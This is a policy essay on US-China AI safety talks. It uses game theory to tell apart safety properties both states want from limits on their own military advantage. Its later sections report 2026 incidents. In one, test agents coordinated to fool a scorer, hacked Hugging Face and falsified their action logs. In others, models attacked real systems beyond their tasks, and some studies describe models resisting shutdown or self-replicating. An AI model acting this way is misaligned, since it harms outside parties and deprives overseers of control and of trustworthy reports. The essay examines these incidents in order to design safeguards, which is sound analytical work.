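# Separating AI safety properties that rival states both want from limits on their own military advantage

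## What rival states are discussing and what counts as a safety property

A safety property is a guarantee that an AI system, or the organisation running it, should provide. Examples include a model refusing to help a terrorist make a pathogen, and a model refusing to help its own country's cyber command, the military unit that breaks into foreign computer networks. The engineering behind these two refusals may be nearly identical, but governments have very different reasons to care about them. The United States loses nothing it values when an American model refuses to help a bioterrorist, and it gains when a Chinese model does the same, because an epidemic started with either model could reach American cities. China is in the same position. But a model that refuses to help the cyber command takes a tool away from the state's own forces, and the state falls behind if its rival's forces keep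 theirs.

An AI system's refusal to help terrorists is a common-interest property. Both rival states want it in their own and each other's systems because it takes no valued military use from either. A refusal to help a state's own cyber command does take away such a use, so it is a constraint on own advantage. Many proposed rules are mixed properties, which serve the common interest but also limit a state's own advantage, often because their wording names an activity ("no help with cyberattacks") without specifying who is asking. The United States and China have now started to talk about AI risks, but they have so far agreed on nothing that would force them to separate the two kinds of property.

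### Models, refusals and where a property holds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies train these models at great expense and sell access to them or, in some cases, publish them. Diplomats care about them because people with very different aims can use the same skill. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that by May 2026, frontier models including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. A bank can use such a finding to repair its systems, a criminal can use it to rob the bank, and an intelligence service can use it to read a foreign ministry's mail.

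A refusal is when a model declines to do what a user asks. Developers produce refusals mainly through training, by rewarding the model for turning down certain kinds of request. The model usually has little more than the text of the conversation to go on, so it cannot reliably tell an attacker from a defender. This hindered defenders in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models in its defence, but the models' safeguards had blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A soldier or an intelligence officer who sends the same kind of request can also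 be refused, unless someone has made an exception.

Where the exception could go depends on the level at which the property holds. There are three:

- **The model.** Training has shaped the model's own behaviour. The property travels with every copy, but anyone who holds the trained parameters, called weights, can train the model further and weaken or remove it.
- **The service around the model.** The provider runs filters on requests and answers, checks customers' identities and closes accounts. These protections disappear once a developer releases open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter.
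- **The organisation that runs it.** A company or agency decides which tests a model must pass before release, who may touch the weights, how to guard them against theft and whom to warn after an accident.

A refusal trained into the model applies to every user, including the armed forces, unless the developer makes a separate version for them. A provider can switch off a filter for a single customer. Pre-release testing and protection against theft mostly don't restrict military use, since a defence ministry can test and guard a model and still use it as it likes. Most of what Washington and Beijing have discussed so far falls into this last category.

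### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that their experts should meet. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese officials from the foreign ministry, four other ministries and regulators, and a Communist Party foreign affairs office. It lists no defence ministry officials from either country. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* contrasts the American description of the meeting as "candid and constructive" with the Chinese description of it as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two governments issued no joint statement and began no joint project.

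The American statement did criticize China, saying that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Misuse here means something a state does, and it is hard to see how the accused state could have agreed to prevent it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the talks modest. The only concrete result came in November 2024, when the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Formal contact on AI risk then lapsed.

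The US-China dialogue on AI resumed after President Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements and said their purpose was to stop powerful models from spreading to criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. That goal is much easier to raise with Beijing than the complaint of 2024, because it accuses neither government of anything. The Chinese side did not adopt this wording. On May 19 a foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue and should work together on AI's development and governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that the announcement gave no scope. There are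 signs that Beijing shares the concern, though. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, the chair's statement called for stronger cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations and extremist groups, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing.

The talks came about four months after the May summit, though Bessent had expected them within four to eight weeks. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States planned to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. Washington also wanted to raise two grievances, the prospect of a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos and the alleged distillation of American models (training Chinese models on their outputs).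 China's cyberspace regulator publicly warned of extreme "loss of control" risks, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it in ways they cannot readily stop. A blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI apply equally to both countries' models.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23–25. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry placed the session under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. So the two officials in charge negotiate tariffs and command no military forces. They may have led the session simply because they were already meeting, but their roles make a discussion of military limits there less likely.

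Both governments published accounts of the summit on September 26, which agree on the substance but differ in some details. The seventh item in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The American text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list never uses the phrase. If the two terms turn out to mean different things, the two sides could disagree about which failures they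 have promised to report.

Another Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting includes a line about jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI", without specifying whose misuse. Under Bessent's May formula, that would mean misuse by private actors only, whereas the American complaint of 2024 was not limited to them. The Chinese ministry's list also mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, but the memorandum is not among the eight numbered items and is not linked to AI, so military risk and AI risk are being handled separately, at least on paper.

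Beijing does not regard the bilateral dialogue as sufficient. When asked on September 28 whether it would be enough for global AI governance, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

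Bessent detailed the American agenda in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and he wanted each government to be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Chinese ministry's September list includes the incident channel but mentions neither testing before release nor human judgement. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert.

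Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as an area for cooperation. The account does not describe any agreed mechanism or mention the dialogue session due that month. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails", but its report does not define the phrase. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

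On November 20 Bessent announced an understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders are expected to meet next in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the agreements oblige anyone to do

The new dialogue and incident channel do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power, and they have no provisions for enforcement or verification. In a November essay, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) explains why they may still be worthwhile. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals understand and reach each other, in the hope of avoiding unintended escalation.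 Arms control, by contrast, would restrict what a state may build or use.

The incident channel shows how such a measure could work. Suppose an American company's agents escape their test environment and break into a Chinese hospital network. Investigators in Beijing see an intrusion from American servers and have to guess whether the Pentagon ordered it. If Washington promptly tells them what happened, they have another explanation to check. The Hugging Face break-in makes this scenario plausible, as does OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. But the message helps only if Beijing believes it. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two governments still lack shared criteria for when to give notice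 and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

The scheme doesn't stop the American military from breaking into the same hospital network on purpose, or require Washington to report it if it does. That is probably why the two governments could agree to it. Lonergan describes them as facing a trade-off, because both worry about miscalculation and AI's part in nuclear decisions but also expect large military gains from AI in intelligence analysis, targeting, command and autonomous manoeuvre. A hotline eases the worry without requiring either government to give up those gains.

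Donald Trump's position is a separate obstacle. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day of his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. In Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he granted that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His claim about China has some support, since Chen reported earlier in September that China had signed the Carolina Principles, a G20 text that discourages AI-specific regulation. But the claim fits less well with Xi's calls for human control or his government's preference for the UN.

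Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy are not fully consistent. This seems fair, since Bessent proposed the notification channel in the same week as the "globalist scheme" speech. Still, Trump's stated objections are about innovation and the American lead, and have little to do with the freedom of the armed forces. He could therefore object to a property that is in both states' interest and places no limits on the military, if it slowed American companies down.

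MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to stay modest, with an exchange of technical practice and no negotiation. Others would build on the talks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Security Council in September that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and only then develop ways to verify each other's commitments. That ban is promising because a state with no use for such weapons gives nothing up. Joint action against AI-directed cyberattacks, which was on Washington's agenda, is harder because both governments carry out cyberattacks as well as suffer them. Any commitment beyond talks and alerts has to specify whose use of AI it limits. Which safety properties could the two states commit to without giving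 up something they want their forces to keep?

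## How to test whether a property limits a state's own forces

A government can take each proposed property in turn and work through six steps, first for itself and then, as well as it can, from its rival's side:

1. State the property precisely: what must the system do or refuse, and for whom? "No help with cyberattacks" is a different property from "no help with cyberattacks for customers without government authorisation".
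2. Name everyone it restrains. A rule for commercial models restrains a soldier who uses a commercial service, but not a defence ministry that trains its own model.
3. Ask the exemption question: if every state's armed forces and intelligence services were exempt, would the property still achieve its purpose?
4. Ask the unilateral question: would the state hold its own forces to the property even if the rival did not?
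5. Ask whether each state wants its rival to have the property.
6. Estimate what the property costs in time, capability and secrecy.

### Where the exemption question goes wrong

One test, which may not be sufficient on its own, is to ask whether a safety property would still serve its purpose if governments exempted every army and intelligence service from it. If models refuse to help terrorists make pathogens, this exemption would leave the refusal intact, since terrorists serve in none of those organizations. But it would completely remove a refusal to help a state's own cyber command.

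The exemption question can mislead when the danger is an accident. For example, suppose the property is that an AI system stops when its operator orders it to. Armed forces may connect powerful systems to weapons and sensitive networks and run them in a hurry, so a rule that exempted those forces would fail to prevent many of the worst possible accidents. Judged by the exemption question alone, the property would therefore look like a limit on the military. But a commander gives up nothing he values when his system stops on command. The exemption question measures how much of the danger comes from a state's own forces, not whether the remedy takes away anything those forces value.

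A safety measure can apply only to a state's armed forces without limiting them. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Only armed forces had nuclear weapons, so exempting them would have left the links with no purpose. Washington wanted the links on its own weapons and wanted Moscow to have them too. They made unauthorised use harder without taking any option away from a leader who had decided to fire.

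Asking whether a state would adopt a property even if its rival did not gives the right answer here. The United States had reason to lock its own warheads whatever the Soviet Union did. It would also almost certainly insist that its military AI obey American shutdown orders even if Chinese systems ignored Chinese ones, because a disobedient American system endangers Americans first. But it would not keep its cyber command out of Chinese networks while China's hackers kept breaking into American ones.

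The reason for a "yes" also matters, because states sometimes restrain themselves to calm a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly do this by itself with powerful AI, and considers the worry that such commitments might help adversaries coerce the country. A state that binds its forces to reassure a rival accepts a limit on its own advantage, perhaps wisely, but it gives up nothing if it does so because its own systems would otherwise fail.

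A state may want a property in its own systems but not in a rival's. An army wants its own targeting software to work, but would be content for the enemy's to fail. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the permissive action links, which is that the United States may again want a rival to be safer for the sake of its own safety, but should avoid giving help that also makes Chinese AI more capable. RAND saw risk management protocols and incident reporting as safer subjects for engagement than technical work.

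Safety and capability can be hard to separate. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it both safer and more useful. They also note that tests for dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear knowledge involve national secrets. They found that verification research and shared protocols are easier to work on with a rival than testing or common infrastructure.

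When a state has to prove that it is keeping a promise, the greatest harm to it can be the loss of secrecy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being watched. Hardware might ease this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with an extra processor that produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done. Rival blocs could each build overlapping parts, so that neither has to trust the other's components. But Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial designs to fall short of the security this would require.

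### The idea behind the unilateral question

The idea that a state might want the same thing for its own forces and its enemy's comes from the nuclear strategists of around 1960. Until then, most people had treated disarmament and military policy as opposites. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that measures against surprise attack were compatible with a national military policy and might even win the support of the military services. A force that can survive an attack has less need to strike early, which benefits both sides.

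Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They based arms control on the recognition that relations between potential enemies involve "strong elements of mutual interest" as well as conflict (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). The three interests they named were avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of a war if one comes.

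In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis later drew two postulates from this work, that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy itself and that arms control does not conflict with good security policy. He quotes a remark by Schelling and Halperin that is very close to the unilateral question: almost every objective of arms control is equally an objective of a state's "unilateral military plans and policies".

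But their idea of mutual interest covers more than common-interest properties. Two states can share an interest in a bargain that requires each to give up a weapon it would rather keep. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from 1961, uses game theory to make the general point that even war is not zero-sum, because one side's gain is not always the other's loss. Several different games fit that description, and an agreement that works in one can fail in another.

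### Four cases with illustrative numbers

The table gives the payoff to one of two states in identical positions, compared with neither adopting the property. The numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Both adopt | Only this state adopts | Only the rival adopts | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident prevention without a race | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Accident prevention during a race | 7 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
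| Own military use worth 3, rival's use does 4 of harm | 1 | −3 | 4 | 0 |
| Own military use worth 5, rival's use does 4 of harm | −1 | −5 | 4 | 0 |

An analyst has to assess all four outcomes. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum's author compared what would happen if only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did, and he favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

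**Accident prevention without a race.** The property saves each state 5 in accidents at home and costs it 1. It also saves the rival 3, because some accidents cross borders. Adopting it gains a state 5 − 1 = 4 whether the rival adopts it too (7 instead of 3) or not (4 instead of 0), so each state goes ahead without an agreement. In *Why Nations Cooperate*, Stein (1990) finds no need in this case for a "regime", his word for an arrangement in which states decide jointly instead of separately. The two governments could still usefully trade technical advice, since a state can want a property and not know how to build it.

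**Accident prevention during a race.** Suppose that adopting the property takes months, and that a rival that doesn't adopt it uses those months to pull ahead. The lone adopter loses 6 and ends up with 4 − 6 = −2, while the rival gains 3 on top of the 3 it already receives from the other's caution, for a total of 6. If both adopt, neither falls behind and each still gets 7. Adopting together is now the best outcome for both, but aiming for it is risky because a state that adopts alone ends up with −2.

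Jervis describes the same structure with Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, and each may be tempted to run after a rabbit. If *p* is the probability that the rival adopts the property, adopting yields 7*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and holding out yields 6*p*. Adopting is better only when *p* is above 2/3, so a state that puts the chance at 60 per cent should hold out, even though it would prefer that both adopt.

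Reducing a lone adopter's losses helps a great deal. If it lost 4.5 in the race instead of 6, the required probability would fall from two thirds to one third. Jervis regards the fear of exploitation as the strongest force behind the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. States that can survive a rival's cheating can wait and see. He also recommends inspection, and breaking a large exchange into a series of small ones so that neither side risks much at any step. Stein calls this kind of situation an assurance game and gives extradition as an example. Some governments handed over fugitives on an informal understanding that others would do the same. Other governments wanted a treaty first, which served only to assure them of this.

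Accident prevention is a common-interest property, even though the literal answer to the unilateral question is no, because −2 is worse than 0. Taken alone, that answer would misclassify it as a constraint on own advantage. An analyst can check this by asking the question again with the race left out. If the answer changes to yes, as it does here, the obstacle is lost time and the property is still a common-interest one. For a constraint on own advantage, such as refusing to help the state's own cyber command, the answer would be no both times.

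How much a delay hurts a state depends partly on whether it is ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that can pause capability research while they continue safety research. In one version of the model, the probability of global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race at full speed, 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 per cent if both do. The leader can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a 12-month joint pause by pausing alone, but it can't pause longer without letting the follower overtake it. If both pause for 36 months, the probability falls to 2.3 per cent. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are poor forecasts, but they suggest that a leader could adopt a safety property that slows it down, even if its rival doesn't, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead.

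**A military use that both would give up.** Each state has a military use of AI that is worth 3 to it and does 4 of harm to its rival. Compared with both continuing, each state gains 4 − 3 = 1 if both stop. But each is better off continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 1 if the rival stops, and 0 instead of −3 if the rival continues. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

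Stein uses "dilemma of common interests" for a situation in which states share an interest in a bargain that each would like to break. The term can confuse, because sharing that interest doesn't make the property a common-interest one. Stein argues that such an agreement has to define cheating explicitly, make it observable and set out monitoring procedures, as the American-Soviet SALT agreements on nuclear arms did.

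Repetition can also help a deal hold. Suppose the deal runs in periods and one breach ends it for good. A state that cheats gains 4 once and nothing afterwards, while a state that complies gains 1 in every period. Complying is the better choice only if each period has at least a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another. If the rival takes two periods to notice the breach, the cheat gains 4 twice, and the required chance rises to about 87 per cent. Slow detection can therefore make a deal fail even when both governments prefer it to no deal.

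A military use can be worth more to each state than the harm it suffers from its rival's use. If the value of each state's own use rises to 5 while the harm from the rival's stays at 4, both would lose 1 by stopping together, so no even-handed deal exists. Better inspection doesn't help, because perfect compliance would only make that loss certain. If the two states value the use differently, one may want a ban that the other refuses, and the reluctant state would agree only in return for a concession on another issue.

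Some proposals fit none of these four cases, because they work only if both sides choose the same version. Stein calls such situations "dilemmas of common aversions", and his simplest example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Drivers want to avoid a collision and care little which side they use, so they follow an established rule without much policing. The missing criteria for the US-China incident channel look partly like this, since a definition of "incident" does little good unless both governments use it. But the comparison is limited, because a state could carry out an attack and report it as an accident.

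### Which game is the AI race?

The case for common safety work depends heavily on whether the AI race is more like the Stag Hunt or the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios about AI safety, treats the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt and capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. This split matches the difference between preventing accidents and giving up a military use. In its scenario on lethal autonomous weapons, a state does best by accelerating while its rival keeps to a limit, and worst when the roles are reversed. But this ranking is built into the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how real governments rank the outcomes.

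*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ > 0 measures rivalry. If safety work slows capability growth, a state that does more of it than its rival loses security. The paper concludes that each state cuts safety to the minimum it can get away with.

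The conclusion depends heavily on the formula having no term for the accidents a state suffers at home, which are worth 5 in the accident cases above and are the reason a state would act alone. It also depends on the size of ψ. If both states give up one unit of capability, each loses 1 and gains ψ, so mutual restraint benefits them only when ψ is greater than 1. The two military cases above correspond to ψ values of 4/3 and 4/5. When ψ is below 1, the formula by itself implies that both states would rather race.

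Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from the assumption behind the race, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and argue that this same advantage makes winning dangerous. A rival might attack before the project is finished, the developer might lose control of the system, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home. Each state would therefore hold back if it were sure the other would too. This makes the race a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

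Their own example shows how easily trust could fail. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction will then go ahead. The disagreement with *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is mostly about what a state expects to gain from being the only one to race. The accident case during a race depends on the same quantity. If the state that holds out gained 5 from the race instead of 3, it would end up with 8, more than the 7 it gets when both adopt, and would be tempted to cheat even on accident prevention, although no military use is at stake.

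### Private, disputed and changing values

No outsider can infer these values from a government's statements alone. Jervis notes that a state seeking cooperation should play down its gains from exploiting the other side and stress its gains from working together. So a government that really prefers the bargain and one that plans to break it may say the same things. Being frank is also risky, because a rival who thinks the state has little choice but to cooperate can demand extra benefits for staying in the bargain.

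Officials in the same government can also disagree. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead for a while, and its supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets built the bomb first. In the terms of the table, they disagreed about the payoff to a state that holds back alone. Analysts also disagreed about whether Soviet missiles that could survive a surprise attack served a common interest or constrained American power. Jervis recalls in his 1978 article that some American defence analysts thought such missiles would make both sides safer. In his later essay, he quotes the strategist Colin Gray's objection that the United States could not accept so much stability, because the threat to use nuclear weapons first helped protect Western Europe.

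A government doesn't always have to settle such a dispute before it signs an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that camps with radically different aims can back the same agreement, some for short-term benefits and others for later ones. An agreement's purpose can also change over time, so support that rests on several hopes may weaken when one of them fails.

Threat perceptions also shift. Jervis reported in 1978 that 36 per cent of American military officers considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided only over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. Technology can change the payoffs faster. If a new model raises the value to each state of its own military use from 3 to 5 while the harm from its rival's use stays at 4, neither state will still want a bargain that had been worth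 keeping.

An analyst should try a range of values to see whether the answer holds. In the accident case without a race, each state would still adopt the property alone even if the benefit at home fell from 5 to anything above 1. The bargain over a military use worth 3 has much less room for error, because its whole gain disappears if either side has overestimated the harm from the other's forces by one point.

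## Properties that prevent accidents and loss of control

Some safety properties exist mainly to prevent accidents. An AI system should shut down when its operators order it to, stay inside the computer systems they assign to it, and not copy itself without their permission. The organisation running it should report serious incidents. These properties mostly don't limit military power, although each has a close variant that would. Several accidents in 2026 show what can happen without them.

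### Test agents in other people's computers

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. By July 11, about 700 of those were attacking Hugging Face.

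METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to an attempt to cheat on the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that a fault in the test had given many of the agents tasks with no solution. The agents pooled their work to find a way to fool the automated scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. That figure is approximate, because METR's three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

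In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because the company shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

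Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even where this could do harm. It found no sign that they had coordinated with other agents, hidden their actions or pursued goals of their own. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and they tampered with records. This is an important difference, but no one in charge had ordered a break-in in either case.

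### How an accident can look like an attack

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by a system of autonomous agents and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions but couldn't tell which model had carried them out, or even whether the attacker had used a commercial service or an open-weight model. OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own on July 21, according to the timeline in Willison (2026). Until then, the public evidence pointed to a capable, persistent and unidentified attacker.

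Both companies are based in the United States, so the delay carried little diplomatic risk. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) considers what could happen between governments that distrust each other. Each might have little time or information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and might retaliate for something nobody had ordered.

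Such accidents can easily cross borders. Anyone in the world can install a package from a public repository, and Anthropic's model could not control which fifteen systems did so. It may also be unclear which government should explain an accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. If those actions had reached a Chinese network, investigators might have found an American model but would have had to ask the British government what the model was doing.

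### Obeying shutdown

A system should stop when the people responsible for it order it to, and do nothing to prevent being stopped. A state would want this for its own forces whatever its rival did. The rival benefits too, because a runaway system is less likely to affect it, and a crisis is easier to end if the other side's commanders can call off their systems.

A state that adopts a rule requiring its systems to obey valid stop orders has to protect those orders, since an enemy could try to steal or forge them. It also has to decide what a system does when it loses contact. If the system always stops, an enemy can disable it by jamming its communications. The rule avoids this problem because it lets each state choose what happens when no order can get through.

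Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to the news article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. China could pass the same law with one of its own ministers in that role, and neither state would gain any power over the other's systems. A shutdown rule would limit a state's own military advantage if a foreign government or an international body could order the shutdown.

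There is already some evidence that training alone doesn't guarantee obedience. In the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which models resisted shutdown or tried to avoid replacement. In the same report, which grew out of a meeting held before the Hugging Face attack, they judge that current systems aren't capable enough to cause a full loss of control. A system may also need a way to stop itself. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

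### Staying inside assigned systems

An agent should enter only the systems its operator has authorised. A cyber command can authorise entry into a foreign network, so this rule would still allow its operations. But a rule against entering any foreign network would take away a use that both states value.

A cyber command probably has more reason than most users to want its agents to respect these limits. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the company's usual safeguards are running. In the tests, the models were told to attack and ran without those safeguards. An intelligence service that uses a model for hacking would probably run it under similar conditions. If its agent then mistook an unrelated company for the target, as Opus 4.7 did, the service could expose its tools or attack an ally.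 Exempting intelligence services would therefore remove the property where accidents are especially likely, even though the property prevents none of the operations those services intend to carry out.

Models seem able to take authorisation into account. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But checking permissions takes time, and a cautious agent will sometimes abandon a task it could safely have finished.

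The rival suffers fewer accidental intrusions and can more easily interpret any intrusion that does occur, because it is more likely to be deliberate when accidents are rare. A state that denies its operations can then less plausibly call them accidents, but it is hard to imagine a government tolerating unreliable agents just to keep that excuse.

### Not copying itself without permission

One such property is that a system does not copy itself onto computers that nobody assigned to it. Developers can still copy it onto thousands of machines, as they routinely do with models. If a system made unauthorized copies, shutting down the original would not stop them. The copies could be running in any country, so a rival has almost as much to gain from this property as the state that adopts it.

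Bengio and colleagues cite experiments on autonomous replication and describe existing agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. They report credible fears among scientists that some AI systems could soon behave like an invasive species on computer networks. They caution that the experiments test separate abilities and do not show that any current system could combine them all.

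Preventing unapproved self-replication takes fairly little extra work, because guarding a model's weights and controlling which machines can run them also protect against theft, which developers have to worry about anyway. Bucknall and colleagues cite techniques for doing this as an example of safety work that one state could share with another, if the techniques reduce risk worldwide and reveal no sensitive commercial or security information.

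Intelligence services may want software that spreads by itself through an enemy's network. A ban on all self-copying AI would rule this out, but a ban on AI copying itself without permission would still allow it. The narrower ban offers less protection, because an operator who gives an agent permission to spread may be unable to call it back.

### Reporting serious incidents

A government has good reason to make companies report serious AI incidents to it, whatever its rival does. Whether to tell the rival is a harder decision, and depends partly on what the rival already knows. If Chinese investigators have found American agents in a Chinese network, it is in the United States' own interest to explain, so that China doesn't retaliate for an attack the US government never ordered. But if nobody in China has noticed, a report would reveal an American failure and perhaps the abilities of an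 unreleased model. China could then repair the damage, but the United States would gain little unless China reported its own accidents in return.

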